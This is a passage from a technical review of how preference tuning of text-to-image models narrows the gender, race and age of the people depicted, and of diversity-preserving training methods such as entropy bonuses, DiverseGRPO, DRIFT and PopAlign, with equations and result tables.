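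Emotion words in prompts changed the age and race of the people depicted as well as their expressions. On average across the models, asking for an angry person reduced the share aged 20 to 39 from 80 to 40 percent and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 8 to 54 percent. Asking for a disgusted person raised the White share from 49 to 81 percent. The models can clearly draw middle-aged people, so the fact that few appear in neutral portraits reflects a default rather than an inability.

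How a generator processes text can strongly affect whom it depicts. In an experiment with Kolors, 46.2 percent of the people generated from English prompts were women, compared with only 0.3 percent from gender-neutral Chinese prompts. The image model's weights were the same for both languages, so preference tuning alone can't explain the gap. The text encoder may represent the two prompts differently, the captions in the two languages may describe different pictures, or preference tuning may have used mostly English prompts.

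### Commercial systems and hidden rewriting

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) compared Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using 400 images per model for each of four neutral prompts. DeepFace labeled about 96 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 97 percent of those in GPT's as White. Gemini depicted mostly women (94 percent), while GPT depicted mostly men (71 percent). The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

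GPT's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced 99 percent men, while "someone" produced 73 percent women. Pooling the four prompts gives a Simpson's index of 0.42 for gender, but the average for the individual prompts is 0.26. DeepFace may have missed some women. If it missed as many as in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, the true share of women in GPT's output would be about 38 percent, not 29.

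These systems may also revise a prompt before generating an image. A language model expands or translates the user's request, and the website usually doesn't show the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. Balestri analyzed only the finished images, so a word added during revision could have caused some of the differences between prompts or companies.

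Urman and colleagues submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", in English without a country, and again for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They compared the rewritten prompts. Those for the US differed least from the version without a country, while those for non-Western and non-English-speaking places differed much more.

To see whether the rewriter used the same few words for a place, the researchers identified words that it added often for that place but rarely for others. Their flattening score averages how much of the added vocabulary was distinctive in this way and how many of the 280 prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Non-Western places tended to score higher, and many of the repeated words matched stereotypes. A high value on one measure can partly offset a low value on the other, so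 a high score doesn't prove that both are high.

An experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave the original prompts and GPT's rewritten versions to two generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. The prompts were all in English and covered the US, the UK, Australia and India. They kept all other settings the same. The rewritten prompts made the pictures more stereotyped, which shows that rewriting can cause stereotyping without any change to a generator's weights. The experiment doesn't show how much rewriting contributes to the White or gender defaults for "a person", because it compared named countries.

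### Dress, setting and faces from named places

Stereotypes about places also appear without prompt rewriting. Bianchi and colleagues found that early Stable Diffusion associated an Ethiopian man's car, but not an American man's, with poverty, and that its images of a "front door" looked North American. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025), Stable Diffusion's images showed Americans and Britons in clothes suited to the activity, such as tennis, hiking or work, but showed people from countries in the "Global South" in much the same clothes whatever they were doing.

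The pictures can lose variety even if the clothes are accurate. The researchers note that the clothing in the pictures of Sudan is common there, but people also wear other things. They measured similarity with CLIP and argue that this adds no bias because Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP. But a weakness shared by the generator and the measure could hide differences between pictures.

Participants in *Back to the Communities* also repeatedly complained about clothing. A Swiss German participant objected to Bavarian lederhosen in pictures of Switzerland, but the French-speaking Swiss participants didn't notice the mistake. A participant from Kazakhstan said the pictures mixed in features from other Central Asian countries. These reactions suggest a limit on preference data, because annotators who don't know a culture well can't mark down pictures that get its clothes wrong. Tuning on their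 choices might make the people more attractive without making the clothes more accurate.

Both versions of Stable Diffusion that Doh and colleagues tested drew "Asian" people only with facial features typical of China, Korea and Japan, leaving out South, Southeast and Central Asians. The older version already did this, so the changes made for version 3.5 can't have introduced the problem.

AlDahoul and colleagues measured how alike SDXL's people looked within each of six racial groups by comparing the faces in 1,000 images per group. Middle Eastern people looked most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White people looked least alike. In the examples, the Middle Eastern men all have beards and brown skin, and the women all seem to wear traditional dress.

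The similarity scores come from the researchers' own race classifier. A network trained to separate racial groups may miss differences within them, and more so for some groups than others. A face-recognition network, which is trained to tell individuals apart, would give a better comparison between groups. The uniform beards and clothes are visible without these scores, and they appeared in a model with no known preference tuning.

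### Effects on viewers' beliefs

AlDahoul and colleagues also ran four preregistered experiments with people in the US to see whether such pictures affect beliefs. Participants looked at six images and then estimated a percentage, such as how many chefs are White or how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Some saw a uniform set from SDXL, such as six bearded men, and others saw a more varied set from modified versions of the model. A separate group of 135 people answered each question without seeing pictures.

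Compared with seeing no pictures, the varied sets lowered participants' estimates in all four experiments. The uniform sets raised estimates of how many people in an occupation are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women wear head coverings. Their effect on estimates of how many people in an occupation are White wasn't significant. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference.

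The experiments show that seeing a few pictures can change an estimate immediately afterward, but not that the change lasts. Participants also had to describe each man's facial hair before estimating how many men have beards, which drew attention to the trait. A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, so a reduction doesn't always mean less bias. The uniform sets were extreme, since users would often see a more mixed group.

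*GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) combined many SDXL portraits into one typical face for each of 40 social roles. A classifier labeled only 6 of the faces as women. In an experiment with 291 people in the US, these composites were as effective as an ordinary data table at communicating bias, and both reduced trust in AI output. But a composite can't show variety, because a role with 60 percent men and one with 95 percent men could both produce a man's face.

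### Which patterns would point to preference tuning

The main audits leave many explanations open, even where the difference between models is large.

| Comparison | Difference | Rival explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL (Wilson and colleagues) | Less varied skin tones in XL | Training data and captions, text encoders, model size, autoencoder, default guidance strength, lighting |
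| Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium (Doh and colleagues) | Younger faces in 3.5 | Training data and captions, text encoders, architecture, guidance strength, classifier errors |
| Eight open models (Wei and colleagues) | Different gender and racial defaults | Training data and captions, text encoders, guidance strength, distillation of FLUX Schnell, add-on weights for Qwen-Image |
| Gemini and GPT (Balestri) | Opposite gender defaults | Training data and captions, text encoders, guidance strength, possible distillation, hidden rewriting, classifier errors |

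Captions can affect whom a generator draws by default even if the pictures are balanced. If captions say "woman" for women but "person" mostly for men, a generator will learn to draw a man for "a person". Stronger guidance can then exaggerate this link. Distillation can remove rare groups, as it seems to have done with East Asian people in the video models.

Finding that a newer model draws younger or more uniform people therefore doesn't show that preference tuning is the cause. Developers could provide better evidence by releasing pairs of models with the same starting weights, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, where only one model in each pair is preference-tuned. If the tuned model drew a narrower range of people across many pairs, with the same prompts and guidance and no prompt rewriting, preference tuning would be the likely cause. If both models drew an equally narrow range,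 the cause would lie earlier in training.

The direction of the change would also help, since in the video experiment it matched whether each reward model favored men or women. Prompts for traits that reward models score poorly offer a more specific test. HPSv2.1 pushed faces toward attractiveness even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face, so a model tuned heavily on it should follow such requests less often than its untuned version. The emotion prompts could also test this, since across the eight models the share of faces rated low in attractiveness rose from 3 percent for neutral prompts to 46 percent for disgust. If the rise were much smaller in tuned models than in their untuned versions, differences in training data would be hard to credit as the cause, because each pair would share its data up to the preference stage.

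## Whether entropy and other diversity terms keep outputs varied

If preference tuning makes a generator's pictures less varied because it rewards only high scores, developers could reward variety too. The classic reinforcement learning method is an entropy bonus, which adds the randomness of the model's outputs to the quantity that training maximizes. Other methods reward unusual pictures, correct the reward model or also use the base model during sampling.

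### An ideal entropy bonus

Give the bonus a weight $a$ and keep the weight $b$ for the KL penalty. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)] + a\,H(\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the average of $-\log \pi(x)$, measured here in natural-log units. The KL penalty contains the same term, so the two combine and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\,b/(a+b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{a+b}\right)$$

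With $a=0$ this is the tilted distribution again. Suppose for now that $x$ is simply the doctor's gender, that the base model draws 70 percent men, and that men's pictures score higher by $\Delta$. The log odds of a man are then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{men}}}{p_{\text{women}}} = \frac{b}{a+b}\left(\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} + \frac{\Delta}{b}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the log odds without a bonus, so the bonus only shrinks them. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, it halves them. The table gives the share of men for three reward gaps, with a stronger KL penalty for comparison.

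| Training objective | Men score 0.5 higher | No gap | Women score 0.5 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty, $b=0.25$ | 94.5% | 70% | 24.0% |
| Same, plus entropy bonus, $a=0.25$ | 80.6% | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| KL penalty only, $b=0.5$ | 86.4% | 70% | 46.2% |

A stronger KL penalty moves the mix back towards the base model's 70 percent, while the entropy bonus moves it towards an even split but can't change which group is in the majority. When men score 0.5 higher, returning to 70 percent takes a bonus of about 0.59, more than twice the KL weight, and no finite bonus produces an even split.

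The bonus also works against any majority, whether or not it matches the stereotype. If tuning has made 76 percent of the pictured doctors women, the bonus brings back some men, which moves the pictures towards the stereotype.

### Why entropy over images is different

This example measures entropy over groups of people, but the entropy of a generator's images also includes everything else that can vary. If a model chooses among 500 equally likely backgrounds, these contribute about 9 bits of entropy, while a 70/30 split between men and women contributes 0.88. If the model stopped drawing women altogether but doubled the number of backgrounds, its total entropy would still rise.

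An entropy bonus over images may not make the groups more balanced. If the base model produced every possible picture with equal probability, the entropy would equal a constant minus the KL divergence from the base model. The bonus would then act as a stronger KL penalty, and the 80.6 percent in the table would rise to 86.4 percent.

An entropy bonus could also make the split less even. Suppose there is no reward gap, but the base model produces four times as many distinct kinds of picture of men as of women, all equally likely within each gender. With $a=b$, the share of men rises from 70 to 75 percent, because the bonus spreads probability across the different kinds of picture, and more of those show men. An entropy bonus reliably evens out the groups only if the method distinguishes between them, as methods with explicit demographic targets do.

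### Why ordinary entropy stays constant

Entropy over images is hard to compute because there is no easy way to calculate the probability that a diffusion or flow-matching model assigns to a finished image. Developers can instead calculate the entropy of each sampling step, known as policy entropy. This works reasonably well for language models, where each step is a choice of word and training can make that choice more or less random.

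Tan and colleagues show why it fails for flow-matching models. During this kind of training, each sampling step has the form

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

The network with weights $\theta$ determines the average destination $\mu_\theta$, and the software adds random noise $\epsilon$ at a strength $\sigma_t$ that the developer chose in advance. The result follows a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its width:

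$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\Big(1 + \log(2\pi\sigma_t^2\Delta t)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the noisy image. The weights don't appear in the formula, so training can't change this entropy, but it can still change where the steps lead. Random paths that used to end in portraits of different people may all end in portraits of the same person, even though each step is as random as before.

In their experiments, an ordinary entropy term did not increase variety. The Vendi Score on DINO features was 2.74 with the term and 2.82 without it. Average aesthetic scores fell from 6.31 to 5.97 with the term, which is unexpected if the term really was constant. This is probably because the software estimates entropy from sampled steps, and that estimate can change the weights even when the true entropy is fixed. The drop could also be ordinary variation between runs.

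Two other techniques borrowed from language models did somewhat better, keeping scores at about 3.4 to 3.5. They hold back the updates most closely associated with a loss of entropy, and they worked about as well with ordinary step probabilities as with probabilities based on image features. So the constant-entropy result rules out a direct bonus on policy entropy, but not every method that uses ordinary step probabilities.

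### Measuring entropy in image features

Tan and colleagues' alternative, perceptual entropy, asks how much each random nudge changes what the picture looks like. The software takes the noisy result of a step, $x_{\text{next}}$, and the point the step would have reached without noise, $\mu$. It decodes both into pictures and extracts their features with a vision network, a procedure written here as $\phi$. Perceptual entropy is then

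$$H_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{next}}) - \phi(\mu)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right] + \text{constant}$$

The fraction is high when small random changes lead to visibly different pictures. Tan and colleagues average it over an image's sampling steps, multiply the average by a weight and add the result to the image's reward. Flow-GRPO then compares these adjusted rewards within each group of images as usual. Adding the term as a separate loss made training less stable.

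They also tried a second version that keeps the distribution of image features close to that of the generator's compressed image space, where the spread doesn't collapse. The table compares the new results with the earlier ones for FLUX.1 dev tuned on PickScore.

| Training | PickScore | Vendi Score, DINO | Vendi Score, CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.226 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
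| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| With ordinary entropy term | 0.240 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| With perceptual entropy (PickScore features), weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
| With perceptual entropy (PickScore features), weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 6.41 | 6.73 |
| With second version (DINO features), weight 0.10 | 0.237 | 6.88 | 3.94 |

The stronger perceptual term cut the gain in PickScore by about half, so the score ended at 0.235 instead of 0.243. The KL penalty reduced the gain slightly more and preserved far less variety. A weaker perceptual term reduced the gain by less and still preserved more variety than the KL penalty. This is good evidence that penalizing movement away from the base model is an inefficient way to keep pictures varied.

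With the larger weight, the pictures became more varied than the base model's. Part of this increase might come from optimizing the measure itself, since PickScore is built on a CLIP network and the CLIP-based score rose most. But that can't explain all of it, because the DINO-based score also rose, and training on DINO features raised the CLIP-based score too.

Tan and colleagues showed 20 volunteers pairs of image sets, one from Flow-GRPO and one from a model trained with perceptual entropy. The volunteers judged the perceptual-entropy set more diverse in 82 percent of comparisons and preferred it overall in 64 percent, although they rated image quality about equally. They were graduate students and researchers who knew the technology, and being asked about diversity may have made them value it more. Ordinary preference data couldn't record a preference for varied sets, because annotators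 compare single images.

Perceptual entropy measures how much pictures vary around each point on a sampling path, not how much the paths differ from one another. A generator could therefore turn every starting noise into a man and still score well if small nudges changed his pose, clothes and surroundings. The Vendi Scores compare finished pictures from different starting noise, but they don't identify which kinds of variety were preserved, and Tan and colleagues didn't measure gender, ethnicity or age.

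### Correcting the reward model

Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of tuned FLUX models found near-identical faces, blame biases in the reward model and try to correct them. HPSv2.1 turns the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well the two match. The researchers noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an over-glossy picture. Their method, D²-Align, replaces such hand-picked words with a learned correction $v$ to the prompt's embedding $e$:

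$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \operatorname{normalize}(e \pm v)$$

They set $\omega$ to 1.5, which exaggerates the correction. They first freeze the generator and train $v$ for 3,000 steps, then freeze $v$ and tune the generator for 20 steps on the corrected score.

The first stage adjusts $v$ to raise the scores of the base model's pictures. Chen and colleagues describe this as removing the reward model's bias, but it probably works partly by shifting the reward towards what the base model already generates. If so, it resembles a KL penalty that acts in one direction, and it could preserve the base model's stereotypes along with its variety.

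D²-Align kept faces distinct. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, it scored 0.251 on the researchers' identity measure, where lower means more distinct, compared with 0.280 for untuned FLUX and 0.391 for Flow-GRPO. Some of its advantage over Flow-GRPO comes from weaker optimization, since D²-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score only to 0.343, while Flow-GRPO raised it to 0.367. When Flow-GRPO used CLIP as a second reward, it also reached 0.343, and its identity score was 0.276. At the same HPSv2.1 score, D²-Align's lead is therefore 0.025 instead of 0.140.

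### What DivGenBench tests

The identity score is part of DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that Chen and colleagues built to detect this kind of collapse. The benchmark has 800 prompts each for identity, artistic style, layout, and tone (brightness, contrast and saturation). Each identity prompt fills in a portrait photo template with one of 3 ages, 6 ethnicities, 2 genders and 40 facial features, such as "arched eyebrows".

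These prompts test whether a model follows requests for different kinds of people. They can't show what kinds of people it generates by default, because every prompt specifies gender, ethnicity and age.

The score is also a weak test of variety within groups. It is the average similarity between every pair of faces across all the prompts, as measured by a face-recognition network. The three ages, six ethnicities and two genders make 36 groups, so if the 800 faces were evenly divided, fewer than 3 percent of the pairs would come from the same group. If the average similarity were 0.25 and a model then gave everyone in each group the same face, the score would rise only to about 0.27, which is still better than untuned FLUX's score.

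The layout test comes closer to measuring default variety, because it compares several images made from the same prompt. D²-Align scored 0.636, above the base model's 0.563 and Flow-GRPO's 0.389. But the prompts ask for objects, such as "three boats", and the score depends on where they are in the image. It would be easy to add a similar test that uses neutral prompts for people and the same face-recognition network. Neither the identity score nor the layout score measures the perceived gender, ethnicity or age of the people depicted.

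### Rewarding rare pictures

Perceptual entropy and D²-Align both score each image without looking at the others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, instead reward a picture for differing from the rest of its group. They start from a simple model in which pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, training changes the shares as

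$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

In this model, kinds of output that score above the average become more common, and the highest-scoring kind eventually takes over. The ratio between two equally rewarded kinds never changes. The equation from Sinha and colleagues predicts that the more common of the two can grow faster, so the two models differ on whether training favors a kind of output just because it is common.

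To keep outputs varied, DiverseGRPO measures how different each pair of pictures looks using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of similarity, and then sorts the pictures into clusters. If a picture's cluster contains $n_k$ of the $N$ pictures, DiverseGRPO adds $0.7\sqrt{N/n_k}$ to its reward.

Suppose the clusters happened to be men and women, men scored 0.5 higher, and the bonus were on the same scale. The shares would settle at about 72 percent men, where the women's larger bonus offsets the men's higher score. Because the bonus grows as a cluster gets rarer, it is better than a fixed reward at keeping the rarer cluster from disappearing. But the clusters might just as well be close-ups and full-length portraits, and then the bonus would not help balance men and women.

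Training also can't reward a kind of person who doesn't appear in the pictures. If 1 percent of the doctors are women and each group contains 24 pictures, about 79 percent of the groups contain no women. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the KL penalty has the same weakness in practice. Training estimates the penalty from the model's own pictures, so once the model stops producing a certain kind of picture, the penalty does nothing to bring it back.

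The second part of DiverseGRPO changes when the KL penalty applies. At each step, the usual penalty is the squared distance between the tuned and base models' predictions, divided by the noise variance. The variance is largest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest there. Yet Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 percent of the change in variety. They therefore drop the division and penalize only the first four sampling steps.

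These changes raised variety by 14 to 19 percent compared with Flow-GRPO, depending on the generator and reward, at nearly the same PickScore. The main comparison doesn't include the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the variety lost under Flow-GRPO the method preserves. It also doesn't show whether the method works better than the standard remedy, a KL penalty, which the researchers left out because it slows training.

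### Several methods on the same generator

Liu, Li and colleagues fill this gap with a comparison that includes their own method, DRIFT. DRIFT also rewards pictures for differing from others in the group. It adds noise to each prompt's embedding so that the model trains on slight variations of the prompt. It also generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on half of them, chosen because they look similar, which removes extreme rewards.

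The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore. The reward ranges from 0 to 1. In the other columns, higher numbers mean more variety. Recall estimates how much of the base model's range of pictures the tuned model still covers. These Vendi Scores aren't comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, because the score depends on the prompts, the number of images and the features used.

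| Method | Reward | DreamSim variety | Vendi Score | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | 0.71 | 0.40 | 38.9 | 0.09 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.44 | 43.1 | 0.14 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.44 | 42.6 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

GRPO halved the Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, and DRIFT prevented only about a fifth of that loss. DRIFT also reached the highest reward, so its advantage in diversity doesn't come from training less. The very low recall figures probably exaggerate the loss of diversity, because recall also falls when all the pictures change in style.

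DRIFT's lead depends on the measure. It trains on DreamSim distances, so DreamSim scores favor it. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, it led by a wide margin on DreamSim, but its Vendi Score was 44.9, barely above ∇-GFlowNet's 44.2 and the KL penalty's 43.7.

Tan and colleagues list the starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as already tuned with DPO, although the release documents for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mention no preference tuning. If Tan and colleagues are right, the model could have lost some variety before this comparison began.

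Liu, Li and colleagues also claim that their diversity reward doesn't change which model is best. They reward each step by the change in diversity over that step, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. The technique leaves the best model unchanged only if the bonus at the end is the same for every outcome. Their own calculation shows that the step rewards add up to a bonus for the finished picture's diversity, which depends on the outcome and therefore does change which model is best. This error doesn't harm the method, because a diversity reward that left the best model unchanged couldn't prevent that model from collapsing.

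DRIFT's effect on a rare group is hard to predict. If nine out of ten doctors in a batch are men, the similar-looking half that DRIFT trains on may contain no women. Pictures of women would then avoid being marked down for low scores, but they also couldn't receive the diversity bonus. Liu, Li and colleagues' main results don't include counts by gender, ethnicity or age, and neither do Liu, Huang and colleagues' results for DiverseGRPO.

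### Sampling in proportion to the reward

*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) introduces ∇-GFlowNet. A GFlowNet is trained to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of searching for the best one, so a picture with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. The version for tuning an existing generator also accounts for the base model's probabilities.

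A GFlowNet aims to sample from the base model's distribution reweighted by the reward. If the weights are exponential in the score, this is the same tilted distribution that is optimal under a KL penalty. In that case, even a perfect GFlowNet would draw 94.5 percent of the doctors as men in the standard example. The method can prevent an optimizer from dropping kinds of picture that belong in the target distribution, but it can't add variety that the target lacks.

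The comparison fits this reasoning, since ∇-GFlowNet and the KL penalty preserved almost the same amount of variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at similar rewards. The result also supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that narrow targets reduce variety more than the optimizer's tendency to drop clusters does. The comparison can't completely separate the two causes, because neither method is likely to have reached its target exactly. It also doesn't count the people in the pictures by group.

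### Bringing back the base model during sampling

An earlier approach leaves the training objective alone. For annealed importance guidance, Jena and colleagues keep both the base model and the tuned model and mix their predictions at each sampling step:

$$f(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end, so the base model shapes the composition early on and the tuned model finishes the picture. Users can adjust the schedule without retraining, but mixing the models requires running both networks.

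Jena and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned on PickScore and on HPSv2. They generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the base model's. At a given level of reward, mixing preserved variety better than either a KL penalty or scaling down the weight changes from tuning. Participants in a 36-person study also preferred the mixed model's images to the plain tuned model's for both diversity and quality.

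If the early steps decide whether a doctor is a man or a woman, this method should bring the shares of men and women back close to those of the base model. That would undo any shift caused by tuning but leave the original 70 percent men. The method would protect variety within each group less well, because the tuned model could still smooth away wrinkles in the late steps and make older people look younger. The main results don't test either prediction, since they compare image features rather than perceived gender, ethnicity or age.

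One of Jena and colleagues' measures could miss a change in age. They wanted a score that ignores differences in style, so they compare how widely the features of two sets of images are spread and disregard any shift in the average. If tuning made everyone ten years younger and moved all the features by the same amount, the score would show no difference. The measure is useful for detecting collapse, but it needs to be paired with a measure of who is in the pictures.

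*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) tries to add variety without a separate base model by guiding sampling with the generator's own features. It reports more varied pictures from FLUX, Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, with little change in how well they match the prompt. Alibaba tuned Qwen-Image with DPO and GRPO, so at least some variety appears recoverable after preference tuning. The reported results cover general variety and composition, not the mix of people depicted.

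### Varied pictures and varied people

A general variety score may depend very little on group shares. Suppose two pictures of doctors of the same gender are on average 0.50 apart on some measure, and a picture of a man and one of a woman are 0.55 apart. When 70 percent of the doctors are men, 42 percent of pairs are mixed, so the average distance is 0.521. If all the doctors are men, the average is 0.500, only 4 percent lower. An improvement of 14 percent, like the smallest one reported for DiverseGRPO, could easily hide the loss of women if it came from more varied poses and backgrounds.

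Released models offer a rough check on whether general variety scores reflect the variety of people depicted. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Kolors had a DINO-based Vendi Score of 7.59, while Qwen-Image had 2.77, the lowest of the eight generators compared. In Wei and colleagues' portraits of "a person", Kolors had a much more even gender split than Qwen-Image. But only 0.3 percent of its people were Black, compared with 20 percent for Qwen-Image, and it drew fewer people over 40. The two studies used different prompts, and Wei and colleagues ran Qwen-Image with add-on weights, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, these results make it risky to substitute a general variety score for demographic counts.

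Measuring variety in faces addresses the problem more directly, but faces can differ while age, race and gender stay the same. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes DisCo, which penalizes similar faces within one picture of several people. A picture of young White men with clearly different faces would avoid that penalty.

The evidence therefore suggests that diversity terms can keep pictures from becoming near copies of one another, and that some sacrifice less reward than a KL penalty does. The main results for these methods don't measure the mix of genders, ethnicities and ages, so whether diversity terms keep it from narrowing is unknown. Researchers who have already trained models with and without a diversity term could find out with fairly little extra work by giving each model a few dozen neutral prompts, generating 100 pictures per prompt and having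 people label a sample.

At least one diversity reward grew out of concern about who appears in the pictures. In *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that generators learn gender and age biases from their training data and amplify them. Their reward measures how well a set of generated images covers a reference set that they consider unbiased. If the reference set varies mainly in the people, varied backgrounds won't count as much as varied people. But someone has to decide who belongs in the reference set, and a generator that covers it perfectly will reproduce that decision.

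## Training objectives that target the mix of people directly

General diversity terms reward pictures for differing from one another in any way. Other researchers have written a particular mix of people into the training objective, or changed the reward model to push the generator towards that mix.

### Why a choice between two pictures can't express a mix

Comparing two images can't show whether a generator depicts nearly every doctor as a man. If an annotator compares a picture of a male doctor with an equally good picture of a female doctor, both fit the prompt "a doctor", and the problem is visible only across many images. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) uses this example, and *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about software engineers.

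Scores for single pictures have the same limit. Suppose men's pictures score $R_m$ on average and women's score $R_w$. A generator that draws a share $p$ of men then earns an average reward of

$$p\,R_m + (1-p)\,R_w$$

If each picture is scored separately, the average score is a straight line in $p$, the share of pictures that show women rather than men. The model with the highest average score therefore draws only men or only women, unless pictures of both score equally on average, in which case every mix is equally good. A KL penalty can make a mix optimal, but which mix depends on what the base model already draws. A score for a whole set of pictures can favor any mix; for example, $-(p-0.5)^2$ is highest for an even split.

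### Comparing sets of pictures

Both papers change DPO so that each comparison involves two sets of pictures for the same prompt. PopAlign starts from the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_i^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_i^w)} - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_i^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_i^l)}\right)$$

where $x_i^w$ are the pictures in the preferred set and $x_i^l$ those in the rejected set. The version by Wang and colleagues, called mDPO, averages over each set instead of summing. To save computation, Li and colleagues then break the sets up again. Training takes one picture at a time and makes it more likely if it came from a preferred set and less likely if it came from a rejected one.

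Balanced sets rarely occur by chance. When Li and colleagues had SDXL draw 100 doctors and 100 engineers, only 6 of the doctors and none of the engineers were female. So they added words for two genders and six racial groups to 300 neutral prompts written by ChatGPT. They used pictures from the longer prompts as the preferred sets and pictures from the original prompts as the rejected sets, with the neutral prompt as the caption for both. They filtered out unclear cases, such as astronauts in helmets, with a classifier and a face detector.

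Wang and colleagues used 50 occupations, 40 of them for training. Each preferred set contained six pictures, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups (Black, White and Asian). Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the rejected pictures without instructions about gender or race. In both procedures, the researchers decided in advance that the balanced set would be preferred.

That decision matters more than the use of sets. If the pictures in each set are independent draws and the rejected ones come from the base model, the loss above is lowest at

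$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\left(\frac{p_w(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_w$ is the distribution of the preferred pictures. The size of the sets doesn't appear in this formula, so ordinary DPO on single pictures from the same two pools has the same optimum. Suppose 6 percent of the base model's doctors and half of the preferred ones are women, and the pictures don't differ otherwise. The tuned model then draws 50 percent women at $\beta = 1$, but 20 percent at $\beta = 2$ and 94 percent at $\beta = 0.5$. Balanced data therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced model, and a weak penalty can overshoot. (Training code for diffusion models puts $\beta$ on a different scale.)

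Training on sets of pictures can still be more efficient. In this example, half of the single-picture pairs show two people of the same gender, so the model learns nothing about the mix from them. But a preferred set of three men and three women has more women than a set of six doctors generated by the base model over 99 percent of the time.

The results of Wang and colleagues fit this reasoning. The table gives Simpson's diversity index, averaged over occupations.

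| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred pictures | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO, one picture against one | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, six pictures against six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Single-picture DPO achieved 71 percent of mDPO's improvement in gender and 82 percent of its improvement in race, so most of the benefit came from the balanced pictures. With only ten test occupations, some of mDPO's remaining lead could be chance. In the same paper's experiments on language models, comparing groups of answers helped when the preference labels were noisy but gave no clear advantage when the labels were accurate.

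### SDXL before and after preference tuning

Li and colleagues tested their models on 100 new neutral prompts, with 100 pictures per prompt. They used DeepFace to label gender and race, then measured the distance between the resulting shares and an ideal mix, with zero being a perfect match. The third column converts the gender distance into the share of the more common gender, assuming the ideal is an even split.

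| Model | Gender distance | Equivalent split | Race distance | HPSv2 score | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 0.417 | 79 / 21 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| SDXL after DPO | 0.294 | 71 / 29 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL after supervised fine-tuning on balanced pictures | 0.307 | 72 / 28 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| SDXL after PopAlign | 0.184 | 63 / 37 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
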